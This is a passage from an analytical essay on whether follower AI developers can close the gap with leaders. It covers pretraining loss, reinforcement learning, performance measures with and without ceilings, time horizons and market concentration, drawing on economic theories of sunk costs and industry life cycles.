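Models of equal size can also differ because of reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan compared the losses Pachocki published with the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, and Faisal and 机器之心 report these figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
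|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its public index rose by only 6 points a year among models that do not reason at length before answering. At that pace, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also scored 12 points below o3, even though it had the lowest loss of the four.

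Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. 机器之心 gives the same loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Each company measures loss on its own data, so Anthropic's 0.279 is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.904, but comparisons within each company are informative.

OpenAI does not disclose the parameter counts of these models, so the table compares models of equal loss rather than equal size. But since matching a rival's loss would not give a follower those 22 points, matching its parameter count probably would not either.

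These gains require computing power. When OpenAI introduced o3, it said that more compute improved performance in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. It had used about ten times as much compute as before, both for training and for reasoning when the model answers. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 therefore comes partly from better training and partly from longer, more expensive answers. A leader with more computing power has an advantage in both, even without building a larger model.

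机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks together with the means of grading them. Making these environments takes skilled work, and a rival cannot learn what they contain from a model's size. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model) lets the model apply it. Models of equal size can differ in all three.

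Pachocki suggested, as a safety measure, that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan replied that limiting pretraining alone could push companies toward smaller pretrained models and heavier reinforcement learning. A leader that stopped enlarging its models for economic reasons would have a similar incentive, and competition would shift to reinforcement learning, which parameter counts do not measure.

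It is much less clear whether followers would lose that competition. At the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov measured for open-weight models of equal loss, they would need about three years to gain 22 points. But this comparison is unfair to followers because every model in Ivanov's sample could already reason at length, so the sample leaves out the jump they made when they first adopted long reasoning. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Distillation also gives followers a cheaper way to acquire some of what a leader's model learned through reinforcement learning.

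### Algorithms that favour large training runs

Some algorithms, such as the transformer, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so they can widen a leader's advantage without being secret. Scale here means training compute. Suppose that avoidable loss falls with compute as a·C^(−γ) under an old method and as a′·C^(−γ′) under a new one. To match what the new method achieves with compute C, the old method would need S times as much, where

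S = (a/a′)^(1/γ) × C^(γ′/γ − 1)

If the new method changes only the constant a, the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1, and S is the same for every developer. A method that halves the compute a small developer needs then also halves it for a large developer. But if the new method makes the exponent larger, S grows with C.

Suppose a method raises the exponent by 0.1 and makes no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP. It would halve the compute required at 10²³ FLOP and cut it to a quarter at 10²⁶. A developer that could run only small experiments would see almost no benefit and might reasonably abandon the idea. The leader would have more reason to use the method and a better chance of discovering that it works.

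This effect matters most when the follower is far behind. In the equal-size example, the leader has ten times the follower's training compute. A method with an exponent a tenth larger would raise that advantage modestly, to about 12.6 times, measured in the old method's compute. Between developers a million-fold apart, the same method would multiply the advantage by four. As followers approach the leader's training compute, they benefit from the same algorithms nearly as much as the leader does.

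The data of Mertens and colleagues neither confirm nor rule out such an effect. Their regression gives each developer a single efficiency factor for all its models, so any benefit that grows with scale would count as part of the return to compute. If new algorithms had increasingly favoured large runs, that return should have risen over time, but the researchers found no statistically significant change. Developers with larger models appeared somewhat less efficient, which hints at the opposite effect, but this difference was not significant either.

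### Who reaches new capabilities first

The view that efficiency gains do not remove the leader's advantage predates most of this evidence. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) set it out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, using a simple model in which scale means the money a developer spends on training compute. An investment i buys f_h(i) operations, which depends on the price of hardware. Those operations produce an AI model with performance f_a(f_h(i)), which depends on the quality of algorithms. Both functions rise as hardware and algorithms improve.

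As hardware and algorithms improve, the investment needed for any given level of performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and leaders benefit from this as much as anyone else. If everyone has the same hardware and algorithms, the developer that invests the most still has the best model, unless performance has reached a ceiling. The largest investors therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even as existing ones spread to other developers.

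The theory is compatible with a shrinking gap in loss, because it concerns the order in which developers reach a given level of performance, not the shape of the curves. Under the growth rates that Gundlach and colleagues use, a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year. If a leader and a follower spend constant sums in a ratio of ten to one, the follower reaches each level of performance about 1.7 years (ln 10/ln 3.92) after the leader. This delay stays constant over time, and a ratio of a hundred to one doubles it to 3.4 years.

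Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, such as loss on a test set, from capabilities, meaning the problems a model can solve. A capability may appear suddenly even though performance improves smoothly. A leader with only a small lead in performance could therefore be the only developer with some valuable capability until the follower reaches the level of performance it requires.

In practice, they argue, leaders can extend their advantage by raising their investment faster than others and by keeping some innovations secret. With the same growth rates, if the leader's methods were four times as efficient, a follower with a tenth of its compute would trail by 2.7 years instead of 1.7. A follower with equal compute would still trail by about a year. To keep that lead, the leader would have to find new methods as fast as its rivals learned the old ones. It could also give up the lead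 by publishing its models' parameters.

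## Why the answer changes with the measure of performance

The gap between two developers' models can close on one measure of performance while staying open on another. Fogelson and colleagues prove this by extending the fixed-budget argument, in which a leader's spending grows exponentially and a follower's stays constant. Their proof helps explain how the gap in loss can shrink while the biggest spender still reaches each new capability first. They use "scale" to mean effective training compute.

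According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, earlier work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo traced apparently sudden jumps in models' abilities to the metrics that researchers had chosen. Fogelson and colleagues build on that work, but examine the gap between two models instead of the progress of one.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

Suppose that both developers start with effective compute C₀. The follower's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. If P(C) is the performance that a model reaches with compute C, the gap after t years is

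P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

The only requirements for P are that it is smooth and never falls as compute rises.

If P has a ceiling, the gap shrinks to zero in the long run, for the same reason as the gap in loss.

If P has no ceiling, the gap shrinks to zero only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

This result rests on the mild assumption that the slope of P, plotted against log log C, eventually moves in only one direction. That excludes curves that alternate forever between spurts and plateaus. Fogelson and colleagues call a measure "meek" if the gap on it vanishes and "mighty" otherwise.

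The boundary lies at log log C because of what logarithms do to exponential growth. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t·log a + log C₀ and t·log b + log C₀. Their difference grows every year, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so on a measure equal to log log C the gap settles at a constant:

log(log b / log a)

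With the growth rates from the worked example, 3.92 for the follower and 14 for the leader, the constant is 0.66. The gap closes on any well-behaved measure that grows more slowly than this one and widens on any that grows faster. This also holds if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

A millionfold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09. The familiar measures without a ceiling all grow much faster, so in practice it is usually enough to check whether a measure has a ceiling.

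### Per cent correct and nines of reliability

A model that is right 99 per cent of the time has two "nines" of reliability, and one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time has three. The number of nines can increase without limit, even though per cent correct cannot exceed 100.

Fogelson and colleagues connect the two through a simplified model of how errors arise. Suppose an answer consists of T tokens that all have to be right, and that the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is its avoidable loss. The whole answer is then right with probability e^(−LT), and for small errors the error rate ε is roughly LT. Since avoidable loss falls as A·C^(−α),

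log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(AT)

The number of nines therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. With an exponent of 0.155, each further nine takes about 2.8 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rates in the worked example, the leader gains a nine every 5.6 years and the follower every 10.9 years. If both start at 90 per cent correct, their performance improves as follows.

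| Year | Follower correct | Leader correct | Gap in percentage points | Gap in nines | Follower's errors per leader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 96.5% | 98.7% | 2.2 | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.0 | 0.86 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 99.86% | 99.997% | 0.14 | 1.71 | 52 |

By year 20 the two models are almost equal in percentage correct, but the follower's model makes 52 times as many errors. A student using the models to check homework would hardly notice the difference, but a bank processing millions of payments would.

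Small differences in reliability also add up when a task has many steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right completes a 100-step task only 36.6 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure would be about 90 per cent. Under the paper's formula, a person who wants a 90 per cent chance that nothing has gone wrong since the last check would have to check the less reliable agent every 10 steps and the other every 105. These figures assume that steps fail independently and that the agent never repairs its own mistakes, so they probably exaggerate the difference.

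Some evidence suggests that reliability does not follow compute as closely as the formula implies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over about two years. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced faults such as failing tools. Accuracy rose substantially across the releases, but overall reliability scores improved only a little. The three companies' scores were close together, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The reliability scores have a ceiling of 1 and deliberately leave out accuracy, so they do not measure how many nines of reliability a model achieves. Still, if leaders should be expected to win on reliability, it is unclear why two years of rapid progress improved it so little.

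### Win rate and playing strength

Chess players' strength is usually expressed as an Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many points in their games. Elo is the logarithm of a simpler quantity, Bradley-Terry strength. A player with strength γ₁ beats one with strength γ₂ with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂), as if each held that many tickets in a lottery. Strength can in principle rise without limit, but a win rate against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100 per cent.

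Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 for *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. They measured the computing power a program uses while playing, which corresponds to inference compute. This is a correlation, but the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had estimated a similar gain, 200 points.

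In 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, and the highest rating any human had reached was Magnus Carlsen's 2882. On these numbers, Stockfish would score about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak. A rival program with a tenth of the computing power would be 242 points weaker and would score about 92 per cent. If both programs then received a hundred times more computing power, they would score 99.9 and 99.5 per cent, and the gap would shrink from six points to less than half a point. Against each other, however, nothing would change, because the stronger program would still be 242 points ahead and would still score 80 per cent. (Programs and people mostly play in separate pools, so comparisons between their ratings are rough.)

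Someone who wants a chess program that can beat any human therefore doesn't need the strongest one. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now run such a program. Much of this improvement came from better algorithms. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern program would have reached Kasparov's level even on an ordinary 1994 computer.

Playing strength may also have a ceiling. Many experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, once a program is strong enough never to lose, even a stronger one could only draw against it. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports the results of thousands of games that the program AlphaZero played against itself. When it had a minute per move instead of a second, more games ended in draws, and White's average score fell from 51.8 to 50.8 per cent. This is consistent with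 the experts' belief but does not prove it. Whether a measure has a ceiling can therefore depend on facts about the task that nobody yet knows.

### Tasks of a set length and the longest task completed

METR measures an AI agent by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. A time horizon has no upper limit, but the success rate on tasks of a fixed length cannot exceed 100%.

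A simple formula links the two. If an agent fails each step independently with probability ε, the longest task it can complete with probability q has about

n ≈ −ln(q)/ε

steps. For a 50 per cent chance of success, an agent that fails 1 per cent of steps can handle about 69 steps, and one that fails 0.1 per cent can handle about 693. As errors become rarer, the success rate on a ten-step task can barely rise further, but the longest feasible task keeps getting longer.

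Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's earlier finding that time horizons doubled every seven months. In their example, a leader and a follower start level in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The follower then moves along the same trend at 55 per cent of the leader's speed. Their formulas give these results.

| Years after March 2023 | Follower's time horizon | Leader's time horizon | Follower's success on one-hour tasks | Leader's success on one-hour tasks |
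|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 3.5 | 58 minutes | 6.3 hours | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | 2.6 hours | 37 hours | 69% | 96% |
| 10 | 67 hours | 14,000 hours | 97% | 99.97% |

After ten years, the two are nearly equal on one-hour tasks, but the leader can complete tasks about 200 times as long. This is meant as an illustration, not a forecast, and the leader's progress in it already looks too slow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The formula gives about 8 hours for that month, although METR's newer tasks are different and harder.

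The independent-steps formula correctly predicts exponential growth but underestimates its speed. If step errors fell in proportion to avoidable loss, the leader's time horizon would grow by about half each year. Doubling every seven months means growing more than threefold a year, and doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold. Agents have evidently gained a great deal from improvements that avoidable loss does not capture, such as reinforcement learning.

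Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, and they inferred many of the time horizons from benchmark scores, so they do not consider the evidence decisive.

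The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A leader whose time horizon is ten times a follower's could have a small or large technical advantage, depending on where the two models fall on the scale.

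### What buyers want

Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. This engineer will see less and less difference between a leader's model and a follower's, and will eventually have little reason to pay more for the leader's. The other engineer wants to give the agent the longest possible task at an acceptable risk of failure, and will keep benefiting from the leader's larger models.

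A follower can therefore compete wherever buyers need a model that is good enough rather than the best. That standard depends on the task and on how people use the model. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works unsupervised. A company that stops checking an agent's work needs a more reliable agent, so a model that was good enough before may no longer be.

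The stakes can rise too. Fogelson and colleagues point out that more capable AI systems can do more harm each time they misbehave, and the same applies to ordinary errors. In the reliability example, the follower's error rate falls by 19 per cent a year. If the amount at stake in each task grew by more than about 24 per cent a year, the expected cost of the follower's errors would still rise, and so would the leader's cost advantage.

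The gap on any given task eventually closes, but it is always still wide on some longer task. Followers could therefore take over established uses while leaders kept moving on to new ones. Their market shares would depend on how much buyers spend on work that existing models already do well, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

These differences also affect whether investing is worthwhile. A leader that outspends its rivals gets only a temporary advantage if performance has a ceiling, but without one the advantage lasts as long as the leader keeps outspending them.

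### Contests that reward rank

Sometimes a slight lead is worth as much as a large one. If a government awards a contract to whichever model scores highest on a test, the leader can win every time, even when all the scores are approaching the same ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their theorems because the reward depends on several developers' performance rather than on one developer's compute. They add that chance can soften the result. If the better model is likely but not certain to win, a nearly equal rival also wins a good share of the time.

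High-speed trading shows how such a contest can develop. When the price of a stock index future moves a moment before the price of a fund that tracks the same index, the first trader to react makes a profit. The Richmond Fed describes research by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, who found that these opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Everyone had become much faster, and the differences in speed that decided who profited had presumably become tiny, yet the opportunities remained just as profitable.

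Such a contest can be concentrated among a few firms without having a single winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of race wins and losses, with about $5 billion a year at stake in stock markets worldwide. AI resembles this most closely where one system works directly against another, as in trading or in attacking and defending computer networks. The comparison is weaker for tasks such as summarising a document, because most customers who want this are not racing anyone.

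### How long the long run is

The theorems establish what the gap eventually becomes, but not how long that takes. On measures with a ceiling, developers that start level first move apart and only later converge. This takes longer on harder tasks, and a follower could run out of money well before the gap closes. In the example based on METR's data, the gap peaks at about 10 percentage points within two years on four-minute tasks, 34 points after about three and a half years on one-hour tasks, and 47 points after nearly five years on four-hour tasks.

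As with the gap in loss, convergence requires some progress to remain shared. It also depends on both developers approaching the same ceiling, which follows from assuming that the same curve P describes them both. A follower without the leader's reinforcement learning environments or specialised data might approach a lower ceiling, and then no amount of additional compute would close the gap.

Using more inference compute to attempt a problem repeatedly raises the success rate toward a ceiling, so this alone gives no lasting advantage on that measure. But a leader could also use its computing power to carry out more tasks at once, and the number of tasks has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues leave open what economic effect this would have.

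### If the compute ratio stops growing

The leader can keep increasing its compute relative to the follower's only while its revenue covers the cost. If customers mostly want capabilities whose performance has an upper limit, revenue may stop keeping up with costs, and the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's may level off. The theorems do not cover a constant ratio, but the same reasoning extends to it easily.

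Suppose the leader always has k times the follower's effective compute, and that both keep growing. On a measure equal to log C, the gap is

log(kC) − log C = log k

which is constant. The boundary therefore moves from log log C to log C. Well-behaved measures that grow more slowly than log C now converge, and those that grow at the same rate or faster do not. The table compares the two cases, using a ratio of ten to one for the second.

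| How the measure grows | Example | If the compute ratio keeps growing | If the leader keeps ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward a ceiling | Per cent correct | Gap closes | Gap closes |
| As log log C | No common measure | Gap becomes constant | Gap closes |
| As log C | Nines of reliability | Gap keeps growing | Leader stays 0.155 nines ahead |
| As a power of C | Time horizon | Gap keeps growing | Leader's time horizon stays about three times as long |

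A lead of 0.155 nines means the leader makes about 30 per cent fewer errors. The factor of three for time horizons follows from the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues use, which imply that time horizon rises roughly with the square root of effective compute. The difference in hours would still grow. It would be 20 hours when the follower's model could handle 10-hour tasks and the leader's 30-hour tasks, and 200 hours when they could handle 100-hour and 300-hour tasks.

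A constant ratio is therefore much better for followers than a growing one, but on measures without a ceiling, developers would be equal only if the ratio fell to one. Because the relevant ratio compares effective compute, a leader can still raise it with secret methods.

If compute growth slowed for everyone, followers could fall further behind in time. At a compute ratio of ten to one, the follower's delay would grow from 1.7 to 3.3 years if annual growth in effective compute fell from 3.92-fold to twofold. Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to expect such a fall. In their model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute in this model halves the growth rate of time horizons.

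## The case that equal models do not make an equal market

Companies with equally good models can still have very unequal market shares. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) compares the best models of four leading developers on a leaderboard where users judge which of two models gave the better answer. Based on the November 2024 ratings, OpenAI's model would beat Google DeepMind's 55 per cent of the time and fourth-placed Anthropic's 58 per cent. The paper considers the models close substitutes and attributes OpenAI's large lead in users and revenue to the company's early start.

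"Scale" here means the compute used to train a model. Most arguments that the market will stay concentrated depend instead on the size of a company's business.

### Fixed costs

A developer pays for a training run once, however many customers use the model. Suppose two companies have identical models, each of which cost $500 million to train and needs replacing after a year. If one company sells $10 billion a year and the other $1 billion, training takes 5 per cent of revenue at the first and 50 per cent at the second. If all other costs, including running the model, take 60 per cent of revenue at both, the larger company makes a profit of $3.5 billion and the smaller one loses $100 million.

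A halt in scaling helps the smaller company by keeping this burden from growing. If a run cost $5 billion, it would equal half of the larger company's revenue and five times the smaller one's. Better chips and algorithms also help. At the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues use, a model of the same quality would cost about $128 million to train a year later, or 13 per cent of the smaller company's revenue. But a company also has to pay for experiments and researchers, and those costs do not necessarily fall.

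Korinek and Vipra add that developers pay a further fixed cost for each field they adapt a model to, but little to serve each additional customer. A single model can edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so a company that sells in many fields can spread the cost of one training run across all of them.

### Why identical products can leave fewer sellers

Equal models make it harder for companies to recover their fixed costs, because customers have less reason to pay one seller more than another. If two companies sell identical products and compete only on price, each gains by undercutting the other until the price covers only the cost of running the model, and neither can recover the cost of training. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, explains that such a market can sustain only one firm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result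 for AI, in which model providers compete away their gains and leave the market unless something makes switching difficult. Korinek and Vipra thought competition in 2024 was close to this kind of price competition, since many observers believed prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

More firms can survive if competition is gentler. In a standard model, firms choose how much to sell and the price adjusts. With N equal firms and total sales of S, each firm sells S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that after running costs, or S/N². New firms enter until this only just covers the sunk cost σ, the money a firm has to spend to enter and cannot get back. The number of firms is therefore

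N = √(S/σ)

The table applies the formula to total sales over the life of one generation of models.

| Total sales | Sunk cost per firm | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | 10 |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | 3 |
| $200 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | 10 |

The market has to grow as fast as the sunk cost to support the same number of firms. Korinek and Vipra likewise argue that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but they note that the market is also growing and that it is unclear which will grow faster. They suspect that rising costs led to the 2024 deals in which larger companies absorbed much of the start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. If training costs stopped rising while sales kept growing, the formula would predict more firms.

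A market with few firms may still be competitive. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers. The price war described above is an extreme case, in which competition leaves only one seller.

### Spending to be better

The formula assumes that every firm must spend the same fixed sum. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) examines markets where firms can choose to spend more to attract customers. In these markets, growth increases the reward for having the best product, so firms spend more on quality. Their higher sunk costs keep market growth from making room for new entrants.

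Sheldon sets out the mathematics. Let u be a product's quality, measured so that a product twice as good can command twice the price. A firm's total sunk cost is

F(u) = σ + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1)

where a is the cost of research and γ measures how quickly its returns diminish. Once quality is high, doubling it multiplies the spending on quality by about 2^γ. As the market becomes very large, the number of firms approaches the solution of

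N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The number of firms depends only on how effectively research spending improves quality that customers value, regardless of market size, which is the total amount customers spend.

| Rise in the price customers will pay when research spending rises tenfold | γ | Firms in a very large market |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 50 per cent | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 20 per cent | 12.6 | 8.2 |
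| 10 per cent | 24.2 | 14.0 |

This is good support for the idea that followers benefit when scaling runs out. The same diminishing returns that narrow the gap in loss also make room for more firms, provided customers' willingness to pay levels off too. If customers stop rewarding extra spending altogether, the earlier formula applies again and a growing market can support ever more firms.

The effect on competition therefore depends on why leaders stop enlarging their models. If they stop because customers would not pay for the improvement, followers benefit under Sutton's theory. If they stop because electricity is scarce or a regulator intervenes, customers may still want better models, and leaders can move the money into reinforcement learning or data. They could also spend it on persuasion. Sheldon notes that Sutton's original analysis was about advertising, with case studies from food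 manufacturing, so spending can escalate even where firms do little research.

Sutton's later work, which Sheldon also covers, allows for several lines of research within one industry. If success in one line takes customers from the others, a big spender can dominate the whole industry. If each line serves customers who have little use for the rest, many firms can survive even though all spend heavily. General-purpose models look more like the first case because one model serves so many uses. A shift towards specialised models in fields such as medicine and law would leave room for more developers.

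Sheldon suggests that genetically modified crops followed Sutton's pattern. Many small start-ups did the basic research in the 1980s. In the 1990s, tailoring crops came to require combining genes, seed varieties and methods for altering plants. This raised sunk costs, and larger companies bought the start-ups. Six firms then accounted for over 80 per cent of the trials of such crops for release in the United States. Sheldon considers this reading of the history plausible but did not test it statistically.

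Sunk costs can also keep firms in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* examined 31 chemical products and found that those with higher sunk costs relative to running costs had more producers, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. The likely reason is that an owner who cannot recover the cost of a plant keeps using it as long as sales cover running costs. A developer that has trained a model is in the same position, so unprofitable followers might survive longer than the formulas imply, though only until they have to pay for the next model.

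### Industry life cycles

*Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) describes new industries as beginning with many entrants offering different designs. In Klepper's account, as an industry matures and its products become alike, firms put more effort into making the product cheaply, and large firms gain more from this because they can apply each saving to more units.

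Suppose the two companies in the fixed-cost example spend 40 per cent of their revenue on running their models, and a $100 million research project would cut that spending by 5 per cent. The project would save the larger company $200 million a year and the smaller one $20 million, so only the larger could recover the cost within a year. It could then lower its prices, win more customers and gain even more from its next project. Klepper's theory predicts that the number of firms eventually falls, along with the rate and variety of new products.

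There are clear precedents in other industries. In *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (1997), Klepper and Simons studied sharp falls in the number of American producers of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. In *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, Jovanovic and MacDonald found that car sales did not explain the wave of exits from tyre making in the 1920s. Based on their data, they identified the Banbury mixer, a machine invented in 1916, as the probable cause. In their model, firms leave when they fail to adopt new technology.

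Klepper also observed that early leaders often came from related industries, as radio makers did in television. Google and Meta similarly came to language models with computing power, data and users from their older businesses.

It may be too early to see whether a few firms will come to dominate AI. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) examines venture-backed companies in 155 digital and AI industries and finds that the number of active firms in almost all of them peaked only recently. In the paper's theory, the outcome depends on how much larger successful firms become. If innovation barely changes a firm's costs, concentration changes little in the long run, but if it lets a few firms produce far more cheaply, most of the others leave. In the median industry, a firm at the 90th percentile was 40 times as large as one at the 10th, compared with 33 times in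 the American car industry when it had the most firms. Most of these companies do not train frontier models, so the comparison is only suggestive for the developers that do.

Figures in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) imply that the effective number of firms (one divided by the sum of squared market shares) in the market for language models rose from 2.2 to 4.8 in the three years to early 2026. This recent entry does not settle the question, because Klepper's theory also predicts many entrants at first.

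### Which theory fits AI

Both theories could apply to AI at different times. Sutton's applies as long as customers will pay enough for better models to make the extra spending profitable, and Klepper's becomes more relevant once developers compete mainly on cost. That shift would make entry easier in one respect but give large companies a new advantage in another.

Much then depends on who benefits from cheaper ways of running models. In Klepper's account, large firms win because each firm profits from an improvement mainly through its own sales. A follower can have nearly the same running costs as a leader if chipmakers, cloud companies and published research supply most improvements to everyone, but the larger company keeps the savings if they come from private software and custom chips.

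Competition also depends on whether the product has stopped changing. A stable parameter count is weak evidence that it has, because reasoning models and agents have changed what developers sell without requiring larger models. As long as such changes continue, a new company can enter with a better idea instead of lower costs. If customers come to want a standard service at the lowest price, the precedents of tyres and penicillin become more relevant.

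### Advantages outside the model

A company needs chips and data centres to serve its customers, even if its model is identical to a rival's. Korinek and Vipra point out that Google designs its own AI chips and that Amazon and Microsoft were working on theirs. Chips cost nearly as much when idle as when busy, so a company that keeps them busy 80 per cent of the time pays about half as much for them per answer as one that manages 40 per cent. A large, varied group of customers makes it easier to keep chips busy. A follower can rent computing power, but the supplier may be a cloud company that sells a competing model. Moggi's *The AI Regime* (2026) treats control of infrastructure as a defining feature of a concentrated industry.

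Developers with popular products can offer AI to the customers they already have. Google and Microsoft have built AI into their email and office software, so millions of people can use it without looking for a supplier. A rival that catches up with an equally good model has to persuade those people to try another product, and perhaps to pay for a second subscription.

The advantage from user data is less certain. A company with more users can collect more examples of what people want and use them to improve its model, which may attract still more users. But Korinek and Vipra say that such data are not the main source of quality gains, and cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the lagging firm if the returns to data diminish quickly enough. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that developers now compete to build the best virtual environments for training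 rather than to gather the most data. Data about an individual customer may be more valuable, because an assistant that remembers years of a customer's work is hard to replace with one that lacks that memory, even if both use the same model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that as models become interchangeable, profits move to stored memory and to the interfaces through which people use the models.

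Business customers face other switching costs. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes two models have equal underlying capability and shows that applications built on them can still differ in quality, because the customer has to adapt its software to each model. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can alter which model performs better, so instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. Suppose a customer could save $40,000 a month by switching but would have to spend $400,000 rewriting and testing its software. The switch would take ten months to pay off, and a better offer might appear before then.

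The evidence on the size of switching costs is mixed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025, although open models achieved about 90 per cent of their performance for a fraction of the price. The paper treats this as evidence of switching costs. But switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so customers may have thought the extra performance was worth the money. The paper also reports that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek, so a large enough saving can outweigh the costs of switching.

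Switching costs can also protect followers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* includes them in its model because without them providers could not earn anything from customers. A small developer whose customers in one field cannot easily switch could survive a price war that would otherwise ruin it.

Reputation matters most where errors are rare but serious. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a buyer would need to see it complete about 30,000 representative tasks without an error. Few buyers can run such a test for every supplier. A developer with a long record of serving banks or hospitals has evidence that an equally reliable newcomer lacks.

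### What competition authorities worry about

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build applications, in May 2023. The following year, it published an update, *AI Foundation Models*, amid growing concern about the market. Silicon UK's *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models* describes three connected risks:

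- Firms that control critical inputs, such as computing power or data, may restrict access to them.
- Powerful companies may use their position in other markets to influence which models people choose.
- Partnerships between important companies may strengthen the market power they already have.

All three could persist even if developers had equally capable models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving large firms, but accepted that some could help competition and that each needed its own assessment. For instance, a partnership may give a start-up computing power it could not otherwise afford.

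Korinek and Vipra give Microsoft and OpenAI as an example of the danger. When they wrote, Microsoft had provided OpenAI with close to $14 billion in funding and was its exclusive cloud provider, while also developing its own models. Microsoft could have used its control of OpenAI's computing power to hold back OpenAI as the two became competitors. Korinek and Vipra also recognise that combining suppliers and developers can reduce prices, because a single company does not add a separate profit margin at each stage.

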